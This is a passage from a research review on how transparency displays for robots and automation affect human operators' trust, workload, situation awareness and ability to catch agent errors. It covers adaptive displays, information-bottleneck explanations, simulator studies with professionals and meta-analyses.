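
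A single response can therefore change the estimate of trust considerably. At the start of a mission, the model gives an 87% probability that trust is high. One disagreement with the robot lowers that probability to about 13%, ignoring any change in trust from one building to the next.

"Trust" in this model thus means almost the same as agreement. The model does not preserve Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, and a participant who trusts the robot in general but spots one mistake looks the same as one who has lost trust.

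### How the software picks a level

The software tries to maximise a reward that combines the quality of decisions with their speed:

R = ζR_T + (1 − ζ)R_W

R_T is the expected time lost through the choice of armour and R_W is the expected response time, both negative and in seconds. The weight ζ sets their relative importance. At ζ = 0.50, a second spent searching or recovering counts as much as a second spent thinking. It counts about ten times as much at 0.91 and 19 times as much at 0.95.

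For each building, the software goes through four steps:

1. It uses the participant's last response to update the probability of each combination of trust and workload.
2. It takes account of the robot's new recommendation and whether the previous one was right.
3. For each display level, it calculates the expected reward over the coming buildings, averaged across the possible states according to their probabilities.
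4. It shows the level with the highest expected reward.

Solving larger problems exactly would take too much computation, so the researchers used an approximation that treats the hidden state as known after the next step.

With ζ at 0.50, the software mostly chose the medium display. It never showed the thermal images, because they slowed people down too much. With the higher weights, it showed the images to participants who very probably trusted the robot. In most situations in the fitted model, the high display was the most likely to move people from high trust to low trust. Akash and colleagues think this happened because people could see when the robot was wrong, and they regard the lower trust as better calibrated.

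### How well it worked

The researchers tested the three weights in two further experiments, with 100 and 97 participants after exclusions. Participants chose armour best with the fixed high display but took longest to respond. With the adjustable displays, both the quality of their choices and their response times fell between those for the fixed high and low displays. With a weight of 0.91, they made better choices than with the fixed medium display but responded more slowly.

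The method therefore lets designers choose a compromise between accuracy and speed. However, it was not compared with a robot that shows the same proportions of medium and high displays in random order, so it is unclear whether adjusting the display to a person's state achieves more than simply mixing displays. If people did as well with that robot, the estimates of trust and workload would provide no benefit.

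For the report's main question, it also matters that the model makes agreement depend on the person's trust but not on whether the current recommendation is right. The model can therefore represent people agreeing more or less readily, but not getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

The model leaves out people's ability to spot the robot's errors in the thermal images. If the robot reports no gunmen, the average penalty for following its advice is nine seconds (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), while the penalty for heavy armour is always seven. If it reports gunmen, the penalty is seven seconds for heavy armour and 17 for light. Someone relying only on the robot's report should therefore always wear heavy armour, for a penalty of seven seconds per building. Someone who could read the images perfectly would average five. In the model, a display can at best push people towards heavy armour,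 so the calculation probably undervalues the images. A model that included people's ability to spot errors might show the images more often and get better results.

Akash and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. They assumed that trust and workload do not affect each other, and they fitted the model to missions in which the display did not change, whereas their software sometimes switched quickly between levels. The Australian researchers suspected that such switching had disrupted participants' reading strategies. The model also treats everyone alike, so it cannot account for a person who is naturally slow to respond or reluctant to agree.

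### Measuring how much an explanation contains

A designer who wants to adjust a display needs a finer measure of its content than low, medium or high. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) took one from information theory in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. They wanted to explain an agent's reward function, the rule that gives a value to each situation and so defines the agent's goal.

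The information bottleneck is a method for summarising details while keeping what is useful for a particular purpose. It looks for the summary that maximises

I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

Here X is the full detail, Z is the summary and Y is what the reader needs to predict, in this case the reward. I(Y;Z) measures how much the summary reveals about the reward, and I(X;Z) measures how much detail it retains, which the researchers call its complexity. Both are in bits. A larger β penalizes detail more heavily and so produces a simpler summary.

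For example, one of their tasks used a grid of 25 squares, each with its own value to the agent. An explanation was a map that divided the grid into coloured regions. A map with one region gives no information about where a square is, one with eight regions gives at most three bits, and one that shows every square separately gives about 4.6 bits. A map that groups squares of similar value can leave out a lot of detail and still be a good guide to the agent's goals, but a map with the same number of bits may reveal very little about those goals if its regions are vertical strips.

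Sanneman and colleagues used this contrast in their experiments, creating some maps that fitted the rewards and others, such as the strips, that fitted something irrelevant. This let them vary an explanation's usefulness separately from its complexity, which experimenters working with the SAT model have seldom done. They measured distortion, the opposite of usefulness, as the average squared error in predicting the reward from the map.

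Participants ranked features by their value to the agent, drew the best path through a grid and rated their workload on the NASA-TLX. The researchers analysed data from 45 people who worked with maps of the grid and 45 who worked with a chart of colours, in which the reward depended on how much blue a colour contained. Each person saw one smoothly varying reward function and one irregular one. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

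| Task | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, irregular values | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, smooth values | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, irregular values | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Colours, smooth values | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |

When the researchers combined the two reward functions in each task and allowed for differences between people, workload rose significantly with complexity in both tasks. But complexity accounted for 3% to 28% of the variation in workload ranks, so it only weakly predicts how hard a particular person will find an explanation.

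The link between distortion and understanding is stronger but less surprising, because participants can hardly rank squares correctly when the map groups valuable squares with worthless ones.

The number of bits in an explanation also does not measure how much effort it takes to use. In the colour task, participants had to interpret the chart and then apply it to a separate grid, and Sanneman and colleagues think this extra step may have weakened the results. Gegoff and colleagues' medium display likewise took more effort to use than their fuller one.

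In principle, a designer could set an acceptable workload, find the corresponding complexity and choose the explanation with the least distortion. The experiments did not test this during a task or adjust explanations to individuals. The method also requires the agent's true reward function, so no one could use it to detect that the designer had misunderstood the agent's goals. Participants never received advice that they could accept or refuse, so the experiments do not show whether people who understand an agent's goals are better at catching its mistakes.

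### A simulation with no human participants

Testing every possible display on people is slow, so a designer might simulate the operators as well as the robots. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) models small teams in which simulated people gain or lose trust as they watch robots succeed or fail. Each robot's transparency is roughly fixed, so the simulation does not test displays that adjust how much they show.

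Kalluri built the assumption that transparency affects trust into the model's rules, then checked the results against an analysis of earlier studies. In that analysis, the correlation between trust and robot attributes such as transparency was 0.45. The simulation produced 0.38, which is within the published range of uncertainty. The model therefore roughly reproduces existing evidence, but it provides no new evidence that transparency increases trust.

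The simulation shows how its assumptions combine. Transparency accounted for 17% of the variation in trust when Kalluri varied it alone, but for no more than 3% of the variation in task success, which depended mostly on the robots' reliability. This pattern also follows largely from the simulation's rules, because reliability directly determines whether a robot completes its task.

In two of Kalluri's scenarios, the more successful teams ended with less trust, but much of that gap came from the different starting levels Kalluri set. Teams with reliable, transparent robots succeeded at 64% of tasks, and their average trust rose from 20 to 38 out of 100. Teams with unreliable, opaque robots succeeded at 33%, and their trust rose from 70 to 73.

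Kalluri suggests that the first group did well because transparency let people verify the robots' actions instead of relying on trust. The simulation cannot support this explanation, because none of its published steps has a person check what a robot is doing. The robots in that scenario were also right more often and communicated more, so even within the simulation the teams' success cannot be credited to transparency.

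## Simulator studies with trained operators

Most participants in the experiments so far were students who had just learned the task, so the results may not hold for ship's officers, reactor operators or pilots. Researchers have tested displays with all three professions, mostly using automation that steers a ship, runs a plant or takes over cockpit tasks. Though not robot teammates, these systems also act on their own while a person supervises and may have to step in.

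The most direct way to test whether results from students transfer to professionals is to give both groups the same task. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did roughly this in its research on control-room tasks, which was not about transparency. It ran three large experiments with novices, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. The transparency studies with navigators, reactor crews and army aviators had no matching student groups, so they differ from the student experiments in tasks, displays and measures as well as in participants.

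### Navigators and a ship that avoids collisions by itself

In van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues' *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity* (2024), 34 nautical navigators interpreted the output of an autonomous system that prevents collisions and groundings. The study used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity, with four levels of transparency.

The team had prepared the displays carefully. According to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, they reviewed earlier research and then observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what a supervisor needs to know. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023) then describes three layers of information, which the designers drew over a radar picture and in tables beside it:

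| Layer | What the navigator sees |
|---|---|
| Decision and planned actions | The ship's track over the next three steps of six minutes each, its speed, and whether it will give way |
| Analysis | The vessel on a collision course in red, another relevant vessel in orange, the type of encounter, and where the ship has room to manoeuvre |
| Input data | Every vessel the system has detected, its classification, and the state of the sensors |

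The designers put the decision in the first layer because a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision. Each further layer shows the preceding step in the system's processing. The first two layers roughly match Levels 1 and 2 of the SAT model, but the third contains the data behind the reasoning rather than projected outcomes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what projections add.

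Navigators had better situation awareness with more transparent displays, and their mental workload did not increase. They took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included the system's reasoning. The effect on task performance that the thesis reports is this longer comprehension time, not better decisions by the navigators.

Complex traffic, in which obstacles left the ship less room to manoeuvre, generally reduced navigators' awareness, raised their workload and slowed their comprehension, whatever the display. But their understanding of the system's reasoning held up in complex traffic when the display was transparent. This is encouraging because it suggests that the explanation was useful even to experts, who might have been able to infer the reasons from the traffic and the collision regulations.

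As in the squad-robot experiment, however, participants may have answered questions about the system's reasoning by reading from the screen. The navigators' task was to interpret the system, so their scores do not show whether they would have overruled it at the right moments. The 70 situations prepared for the experiment also excluded bad weather and technical failures, and the ship was never on a collision course with more than one other vessel. A navigator who quickly understands a sound plan might still fail to notice when a plan rests on a faulty sensor reading.

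Students in the second IMPACT experiment also took longer with the fullest display. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution in time-critical uses, although a modest delay may be harmless on a ship with six-minute planning steps.

### Reactor crews and two kinds of automation

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. In the first two, the interface showed the activity of automation that works on individual parts of the plant. Such automation includes controllers that regulate values such as temperature and pressure, interlocks that block actions that would be dangerous at that moment, and programs that switch groups of components on or off in a set order. Crews performed better when they could see this activity.

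In the third experiment, automation took control of the plant by carrying out the operating procedures, and the crews followed its work on displays dedicated to the agent. The earlier benefits of transparency did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that transparency seems to help with component-level automation, but that designers should be careful about assuming it also helps with automation that acts as an agent. That warning applies to robots, which also choose and carry out sequences of actions.

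The third experiment is probably the 2009 simulator experiment, reported in the same article, that Skraaning and colleagues cite as evidence that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes its set-up. The automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power and did basic monitoring, while the operators helped when something failed. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant. The researchers also varied the overview displays, the complexity of the scenarios and the staffing of several reactor units at once.

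Several things could explain why transparency did not help. Crews may have gained little from an explanation of automation they did not know, the separate displays may have competed with the plant's own instruments, or the other experimental changes may have hidden a benefit. The experiment also came five years before the SAT model, so it did not test displays that followed the model's levels. The result is a good reason to doubt that every explanation of an agent will help, but weak evidence against a well-designed one.

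The quality of the interface design mattered even for the simpler automation. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (2002) describes two experiments, probably the first two in the later article, in which licensed operators dealt with malfunctions of the automation. One interface gave graphical and verbal feedback about what the automation was doing, and the other left operators to infer it. The first experiment revealed specific faults in the design and found no clear effect of the feedback on how well operators and automation performed together, but the second found a clear effect.

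These two experiments come closer than the navigator study to testing whether transparency helps people handle an agent's errors, because the automation malfunctioned. But joint performance combines everything the operators and the automation did, without separating necessary interventions from unnecessary ones. It therefore cannot show whether operators became better at recognising faults or just intervened more readily.

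### An artificial crew member in a helicopter

Helicopter studies come closest to robot teaming. Brand and Schulte (2021) describe missions in which the crew of a military helicopter also operates several uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit. A software agent acts as an extra crew member. It estimates the crew's workload and identifies their current and upcoming tasks, then chooses how strongly to intervene.

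A workload-adaptive agent can be confusing because it may help in one situation and hold back in another that looks much the same. In *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application*, Roth, Schulte and colleagues (2020) used the SAT model to help crews notice, understand and anticipate the agent's support. The design covered help with managing the aircraft's systems and mission planning shared by the crew and the agent.

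Situation awareness and performance both improved in the experiment, and the trust questionnaires suggested that people saw the agent as more human-like. The study's summary omits the number of participants and whether they were pilots. The study is useful evidence about a demanding cockpit task, but without those details it cannot settle whether results from students hold for professionals.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent* (Brand, Ebersoldt and colleagues, 2018), the agent was made to communicate more like a human co-pilot. Participants' situation awareness improved, and they rated the agent as more intelligent and human-like. The ratings are unsurprising given the change in manner. The gain in awareness could have come from the manner or from the additional information the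 agent gave. A control condition with the same manner and no extra information would show how much of the gain came from the content.

### Army aviators and an extra panel

The US Army experiment by Vogl and colleagues tested 24 rated aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. They did four tasks at once in a desktop simulation: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. Software estimated their workload from the demands of these tasks and could take over any of them. The software performed roughly as well as a novice and was designed to score 80% to 85%.

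In half of the ten-minute sessions, a panel at the side of the screen showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would take over a task or hand it back. Without the panel, aviators saw only a set of switches. The researchers also varied the handover. In "forced" sessions the software made the handover by itself, and in "voluntary" sessions it suggested one and the aviator decided.

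Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel raised workload, made multitasking less efficient and harmed situation awareness, so they advised showing such information only selectively or on demand. Their own averages do not fit these conclusions. They had reversed the signs of the performance scores so that a higher number would mean more workload. The table shows the scores with their original signs, so higher scores on the first three measures mean better performance.

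| Average result | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Communications | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Perception (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
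| NASA-TLX workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Unless the published table is wrong, aviators multitasked more efficiently and responded better to the warning lights with the panel. These were the only two workload measures on which the panel made a significant difference. NASA-TLX ratings were almost identical with and without the panel (p = .765), as were the ratings aviators gave every 30 seconds during the task.

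The main statistical evidence for higher workload is a test on seven principal components, which are weighted sums of ten original measures. The test found a significant difference between displays (p = .002), but it does not show which display imposed more work, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

Vogl and colleagues measured awareness with Endsley's SAGAT, and the results are mixed. Comprehension was significantly lower with the panel (p = .006), mostly when the software switched tasks by itself. One comprehension question was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, so aviators with the panel may have kept track of this less well. But projection was much higher with the panel (p < .001), although the researchers describe it as better without. Some projection questions, such as how many seconds remained until the next workload rating, had little to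 do with flying.

Unlike the displays in most robot experiments, the panel mainly showed the software's estimates about the aviator, which belong to Lyons's human state model. It did not help aviators judge whether the software was tuning a radio correctly. It also let them adjust how the software made its decisions, so any effect could be due to this extra control rather than the information.

Voluntary handovers had clearer benefits. Aviators understood the situation better and scored higher on communications when they decided whether to hand over a task. The panel did not significantly affect trust. Having to approve a change gives an operator a reason to notice it, which may improve awareness more than an explanation that appears after the software has acted.

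### In the main display or beside it

Trained operators have practised where to look and when. Information on an instrument they already check fits that habit, while a separate panel adds another place to look. This could explain why transparency helped reactor crews with component-level automation but not when the agent had its own displays. The navigators' display, which put much of its information directly on the radar picture, improved awareness without raising workload.

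The aviators' eye movements partly support this idea. With the side panel open, they looked back at the tracking task and the fuel tanks less often. Vogl and colleagues interpret frequent returns as a sign of awareness, so by their standard the panel reduced awareness. But tracking scores were nearly the same, about 79 without the panel and 80 with it. The aviators may have needed fewer glances, or the task may have been easy enough to do with some inattention that would hurt performance in a real cockpit.

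None of these studies isolates the effect of where information is placed. The nuclear experiments also changed the kind of automation, and the navigators had tables beside the radar as well as symbols on it. The robot study in which students shared nine robots did compare placements, and scores did not differ significantly. But students may be the wrong people to test, because they have no established way of scanning the screen that a placement could disrupt. A better experiment would give trained operators identical information in both positions and include an agent error that they could catch only by using that information.

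### Experts who are new to the agent

An experiment that recruits professionals may not use their expertise. The army aviators knew how to fly, but they had to learn the four desktop tasks and pass a training threshold before they could begin. The reactor operators in the 2009 experiment knew the plant but not the automation that ran it. The navigators could draw on their knowledge of traffic, but they usually solve collision problems themselves. When the designers tried out the displays with two navigators, they focused on how the navigators thought the system would resolve each conflict rather than on how the navigators would have resolved it.

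An expert who forms a plan before comparing it with the agent's can check the agent independently, but may also reject a sound plan because it is unfamiliar. Students seldom have a strong plan of their own, so a display that helps them refuse bad advice might mainly help experts avoid refusing good advice. Measuring acceptance rates separately for right and wrong advice would reveal such a difference, but the published findings for these professionals concern awareness, workload, time and overall performance.

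Laboratory findings about automation have not always held for professionals. Researchers often expect people to perform worse after a failure, and to lose awareness, as automation takes over more of their work. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for this in the 2009 nuclear data. They identified 17 probable cases in which operators had lost track of events, but further analysis did not reveal the expected loss of performance. Two experiments with automated procedures also failed to match the prediction. These results concern the amount of automation and not its transparency, but they are a warning against assuming that the complacency seen in students will appear to the same degree in a trained crew. (The warning has limits, since most participants in one of the procedure experiments were engineers who worked alone.)

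Small samples add to the uncertainty. If each of the 34 navigators had used every display, a simple comparison of two displays would have about an 80% chance of detecting a change in workload half as large as the standard deviation of individual changes. With 24 aviators, the change would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations. The 131 students in the 2024 vehicle-selection experiment were enough to detect a change of about 0.25 standard deviations. Workload could therefore have risen moderately among professionals even where studies found no significant increase. Even Chen, who reported no increase in a 2021 summary, cited Skraaning and Jamieson and listed the effect on workload as a topic for future research.

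### From ships and reactors to robots

A navigator supervising an autonomous ship and a soldier supervising a robot both have to recognise what the machine is going to do, judge whether that suits the situation and decide whether to take control. The finding that navigators understood a system better when they could see its reasoning is therefore relevant to robots, as is the failure of the agent displays in the nuclear simulator.

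However, these operators work in very different settings. Ships follow shared collision regulations, so a navigator often knows what the system should do before seeing its plan, whereas a robot moving among soldiers has no equally settled rules. Reactor crews work from written procedures in a control room, with colleagues who may notice what one person misses. A soldier on foot may have a small screen, little time and a need to look away from it.

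Nuclear researchers have become increasingly interested in failures that a display may not reveal. In *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (2024), Skraaning describes automation that keeps pursuing its goals without detecting a fault in the plant, and automatic systems that work against each other. His group has begun to test operators individually on such failures. Robots could fail in similar ways. For example, two robots trying to clear the same route could block each other. Each robot's stated reasons might be accurate, but the operator would still have to see how the two plans interacted.

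The studies of professionals discussed here used simulated tasks. Vogl and colleagues recommend testing in more realistic simulators, then in real aircraft, and eventually in the field. Researchers studying robots could start with military exercises, recording each time an operator overrides a robot or lets it continue and having observers judge afterwards whether the decision was right.

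## Reviews and pooled analyses

Most experiments on transparency have too few participants to detect modest effects, and their results often conflict. Combining the results can give more precise estimates, or at least show why the experiments disagree. Researchers have combined them in several ways since 2017, and their conclusions range from a large benefit to no demonstrable benefit.

### The first five studies

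In 2017 Bhaskara reviewed the five studies then available: the two IMPACT experiments, the squad-robot experiment, the first convoy experiment and the study of planning routes on foot. People usually performed better when the agent showed its reasoning. Adding more information beyond that did not reliably help and seemed to do harm in two of the studies.

In the convoy experiment, people accepted more wrong proposals when they saw the age of the agent's information. In the version of the route study where a robot accompanied the soldiers, people with the simplest display used the most fuel, but those with predictions used significantly more than those with the middle display. Neither the robot's battery use nor the soldiers' own energy use followed this pattern, so the evidence that predictions did harm in this study comes from one of several measures.

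Bhaskara discussed correct rejections and false alarms separately, and described the convoy study as the only one that measured false alarms. But when people must choose between two options, the correct rejection and false alarm rates always add up to 100%, so the convoy results can be put on the same scale as those from IMPACT.

| Share of wrong advice refused | First IMPACT experiment | First convoy experiment |
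|---|---|---|
| Plan or recommendation only | 55% | 46% |
| With reasons | 67% | 81% |
| With reasons and uncertainty | 81% | – |
| With reasons and age of report | – | 56% |

Giving people reasons helped them catch errors in both tasks. The results differ only in the effect of the last information added, which was not the same in each experiment. This difference is weak evidence for a general rule that too much information overwhelms people, although Bhaskara suggested that it might do so.

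The results for trust were less consistent. In IMPACT, trust rose when uncertainty information was added. In the squad-robot experiment, it rose when predictions were added, and uncertainty information did not raise it further. In the convoy experiment, trust was lowest in the group that made the best decisions. Bhaskara concluded that trust seems to increase with transparency up to a point, but trust ratings in the convoy experiment fell and then rose. The studies showed no effect on rated workload, and decisions took longer with more information only in the route study with the robot.

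Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft's 2020 successor, *Agent transparency: A review of current theory and evidence*, also covered five experiments. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the review found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately, possible evidence that it improves situation awareness, and a possible increase in workload, based on pupil size in one study. The review again found that more transparency did not consistently improve performance.

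### Seventeen studies and three kinds of task

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched more systematically for their 2022 review. They looked in three databases for peer-reviewed experiments in safety-critical fields, published between 2000 and the start of 2021. They screened 1,575 papers by title and abstract, read 59 in full and kept 17, the oldest from 2014. About half of those 17 were military. They then grouped the studies by what participants had to do.

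| Task | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to an agent's proposals | 6 | One study, with mixed results | No change | Mostly better decisions, with mixed response times |
| Supervising an agent and stepping in | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower or unchanged | Mostly better |
| Monitoring only | 6 | Mostly unchanged | Mixed | Rarely measured |

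The reviewers concluded that transparency shows promise for the first two kinds of task, without adding workload. Only two of the 17 studies found an increase in workload. In one, people's gaze rested longer on the squad robot's display when it showed more information. In the other, people supervising a simple robot gave higher NASA-TLX ratings, mainly for physical demand, perhaps because they had more text to read.

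The positive trend for supervision comes mainly from two uncrewed-aircraft studies by the same team and the first two nuclear simulator experiments. The third nuclear experiment, in which automation ran the whole plant, had the opposite result. Most participants across the 17 studies were not experts in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

The reviewers could not pool the results numerically because many studies reported too few statistics, so they counted improvements, declines and null results. With this method, a null result from a small study counts the same as one from a large study, although the small study could easily have missed a real benefit or harm.

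The count also depends on which studies qualified. The reviewers noted that decision accuracy did not decline with transparency in any study that measured it. But they excluded technical reports, the form in which the Army published its convoy experiments, and none of the studies they describe matches the convoy task. Including those experiments would have added a case in which extra information led people to accept more wrong advice.

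Airline pilots who evaluated proposed diversions checked the plans less often when the planning software was more transparent. This outcome is hard to classify as good or bad, because the pilots may have understood the plans and needed fewer checks, or they may have relied on the software too readily.

### A large benefit in one meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines effect sizes across studies instead of counting significant results. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) covers transparency in many kinds of automation. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports the main estimates from that meta-analysis, along with separate figures for routine work and for recovery after the automation fails.

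| Effect of more transparency | Overall | Routine tasks | Failure recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |

The units are presumably standard deviations, since one value is greater than 1 and cannot be a correlation. An effect of −0.99 on errors is large. If errors follow a normal curve, about 84% of people with the more transparent system would make fewer errors than the average person with the less transparent one. For failure recovery, the figure would be about 67%.

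Transparency reduced errors less than half as much when the automation failed, but it increased trust and dependence more. Short defines dependence as how often people use automation when it is available. Greater dependence would be harmful if people were following automation that had just failed, but reasonable if they were returning to it once it worked again. Errors still fell overall, so making people follow failing automation more often cannot have been the only effect of the extra information.

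For decision time and workload, Tatasciore and colleagues summarise the reviews of transparency as typically finding no cost.

### No clear benefit in another

*How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) describes a meta-analysis with stricter inclusion rules. Experiments had to be randomised and controlled, put participants in a situation with some uncertainty and vulnerability, and disclose information about the automation in one of several predefined ways. Of the 46 eligible experiments, 30 measured task performance.

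Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* compared displays that differed by one type of information. For example, an experimenter might add the agent's reasons to a display of its status, or add predictions to a display that already showed both. Ten studies provided usable results for this comparison, and Rajabiyazdi reports that they do not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average. The thesis behind this work found little evidence that transparency works as a general design principle.

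Transparency may still have a benefit, since ten varied studies could easily fail to establish one. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk of publication bias, which arises when researchers are less likely to publish null results. Some eligible studies did not report data in a form that a meta-analysis could use.

### Why the two meta-analyses differ

An obvious reason the analyses differ is that they include different studies. Rajabiyazdi counts 81 studies in the analysis by Sargent and colleagues, while the smaller comparison has ten. A larger collection gives a more precise average, but that average may combine very different tasks and displays. A smaller one is easier to interpret but more likely to miss an effect.

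The comparisons also differed. Short reports that Sargent and colleagues included studies that introduced transparency or raised its level, whereas Rajabiyazdi looked at one added type of information at a time. A large change to a display should have a larger effect than a small one. In the first IMPACT experiment, for instance, adding reasons to the sparsest display improved accuracy, and adding uncertainty to create the fullest display improved it further.

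The outcomes also differed. Sargent and colleagues' largest effect was on error rates. Task performance can also include speed, targets detected or goals achieved, which a display that explains a route recommendation may not improve. In the convoy experiments, people detected about as many threats when the agent gave reasons as when it didn't, even when the reasons greatly reduced how often they wrongly accepted its recommendations.

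Finally, the statistical model affects how certain the average looks. A fixed-effect model assumes that every study estimates the same true effect. A random-effects model, which Rajabiyazdi used, allows the true effect to vary between studies and weights each study by

w = 1/(v + τ²)

Here v is the study's own sampling variance and τ² is the variance of the true effects. When the studies' results differ widely, τ² is large, which makes the weights more equal and the average less certain.

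Suppose four experiments find effects of 1.0, 0.8, 0.1 and −0.3, each with a standard error of 0.2. The average effect is 0.4 under both a fixed-effect model and a standard random-effects model. The fixed-effect model gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.60, so the benefit looks reliable. The random-effects model gives an interval of −0.19 to 0.99, which includes zero.

Rajabiyazdi's method also includes a prediction interval, the range in which the effect for a new system is likely to fall. In the example, it would run from about −2.4 to 3.2, so wide that a designer could learn almost nothing from it about a particular new display, even if the average benefit were real.

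The two meta-analyses are therefore compatible. Transparency may have reduced errors in many published experiments, but that would not guarantee that adding another item of information improves performance in a new task.

### Six experiments with the same task

In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues avoided much of this variation by pooling six of their group's vehicle-selection experiments. They did so because the two latest experiments, in which people could choose their own display, had not clearly reproduced the earlier benefits of a fixed high-transparency display.

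The pooled analysis used the difference between the fixed low-transparency and fixed high-transparency displays in each experiment. It combined these differences in a random-effects model that gave more weight to the more precise experiments. The time-pressure experiment was excluded from the analysis of decision time because the time available was manipulated. One of the new experiments was excluded from the analysis of workload, trust and usability because participants gave a single rating for a block that mixed both displays.

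| Outcome | Experiments | Effect of the fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 6 | Higher |
| Wrong advice refused | 6 | No significant change |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 6 | Higher |
| Tendency to agree (negative c) | 6 | Stronger |
| Time for correct decisions | 5 | Shorter |
| Rated workload | 5 | Lower |
| Rated trust | 5 | Higher |
| Rated usability | 5 | Higher |

The effects on acceptance of correct advice in the two new experiments were small to medium, at 0.43 and 0.46 standard deviations. In the first, the effect on bias was 0.54, but there was no benefit for sensitivity. In the second, the overall test across three displays was not significant, but the confidence interval for the direct comparison between the fixed low and high displays excluded zero. The overall test was less direct because it also included the display that participants could adjust.

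The pooled result is less certain for refusals than for acceptances because the agent gave wrong advice much less often than right advice. In the second new experiment, each of the 88 participants saw about 40 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones with each display. From these numbers alone, the margin of error would be roughly 1.4 percentage points for the difference in acceptances and about 4 points for the difference in refusals. Pooling narrows these margins, but a nonsignificant change does not rule out a small gain or loss.

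Tatasciore and colleagues report that all four earlier experiments in the pool showed higher sensitivity with the fuller display. The 2021 experiment on decision risk by Loft and others found no gain in accuracy, so it does not seem to be among them. Differences in the task or the displays may justify leaving it out, but including it would probably have reduced the average gain in sensitivity.

The researchers included their own disappointing recent results, and they argue that pooled analyses should cover null findings as well as successes. Still, all six experiments came from one group and used one task, mostly with students. The agreement between the experiments is good evidence about that task, but it can't show how well the results would carry over to a robot in the field.

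### How sensitivity can rise without more refusals

It may seem odd that people became better at telling right advice from wrong and yet refused no more of the wrong advice. Rearranging the formulas for sensitivity and bias shows how this can happen:

Right advice accepted = Φ(d′/2 − c)

Wrong advice refused = Φ(d′/2 + c)

Φ is the inverse of z and converts a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. An increase in d′ raises both rates. A more negative c, meaning a stronger tendency to agree, raises acceptances further but lowers refusals. If c falls by half as much as d′ rises, the two effects on refusals cancel and only acceptances rise.

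This is close to what happened in the 2024 experiment on stated confidence, where the agent was right 75% of the time. The middle column below is hypothetical and shows what the formulas predict if the high display had increased people's sensitivity by the same amount without making them more inclined to agree.

| | Low display | High display, bias unchanged | High display, actual bias |
|---|---|---|---|
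| d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| c | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Right advice accepted | 88% | 91% | 93% |
| Wrong advice refused | 74% | 80% | 75% |
| All decisions correct | 84% | 88% | 88% |

(The percentages are slightly higher than the observed ones because average values of d′ and c do not convert exactly into average rates.)

People could have used their improved judgement to catch about five more of every hundred errors. Instead, they accepted about two more of every hundred correct recommendations. Total accuracy would have been almost the same either way.

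The pooled result differs from the results of the two IMPACT experiments, in which fuller displays increased refusals. The agents in the two tasks made different kinds of error, so averaging across them would give a modest gain in refusals that may not describe either task.

### What average accuracy leaves out

When most advice is right, total accuracy depends mainly on how often people accept it. If an agent is right with probability p,

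Accuracy = p × (right advice accepted) + (1 − p) × (wrong advice refused)

When an agent is right 80% of the time, the rate of accepting right advice counts four times as much toward total accuracy as the rate of refusing wrong advice. If a new display raised acceptance of right advice by five percentage points, refusal of wrong advice could fall by up to 20 points without lowering total accuracy. With an agent that is right 95% of the time, refusal of wrong advice could fall by up to 95 points, so operators could go from catching nearly every error to catching none with no loss in total accuracy.

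A meta-analysis of total error rates has the same weakness. The large effect Sargent and colleagues found could mean that people rejected bad advice much more often, accepted good advice much more often, or both. Their separate figures for failures are more informative and show a smaller benefit where people most need to catch a problem.

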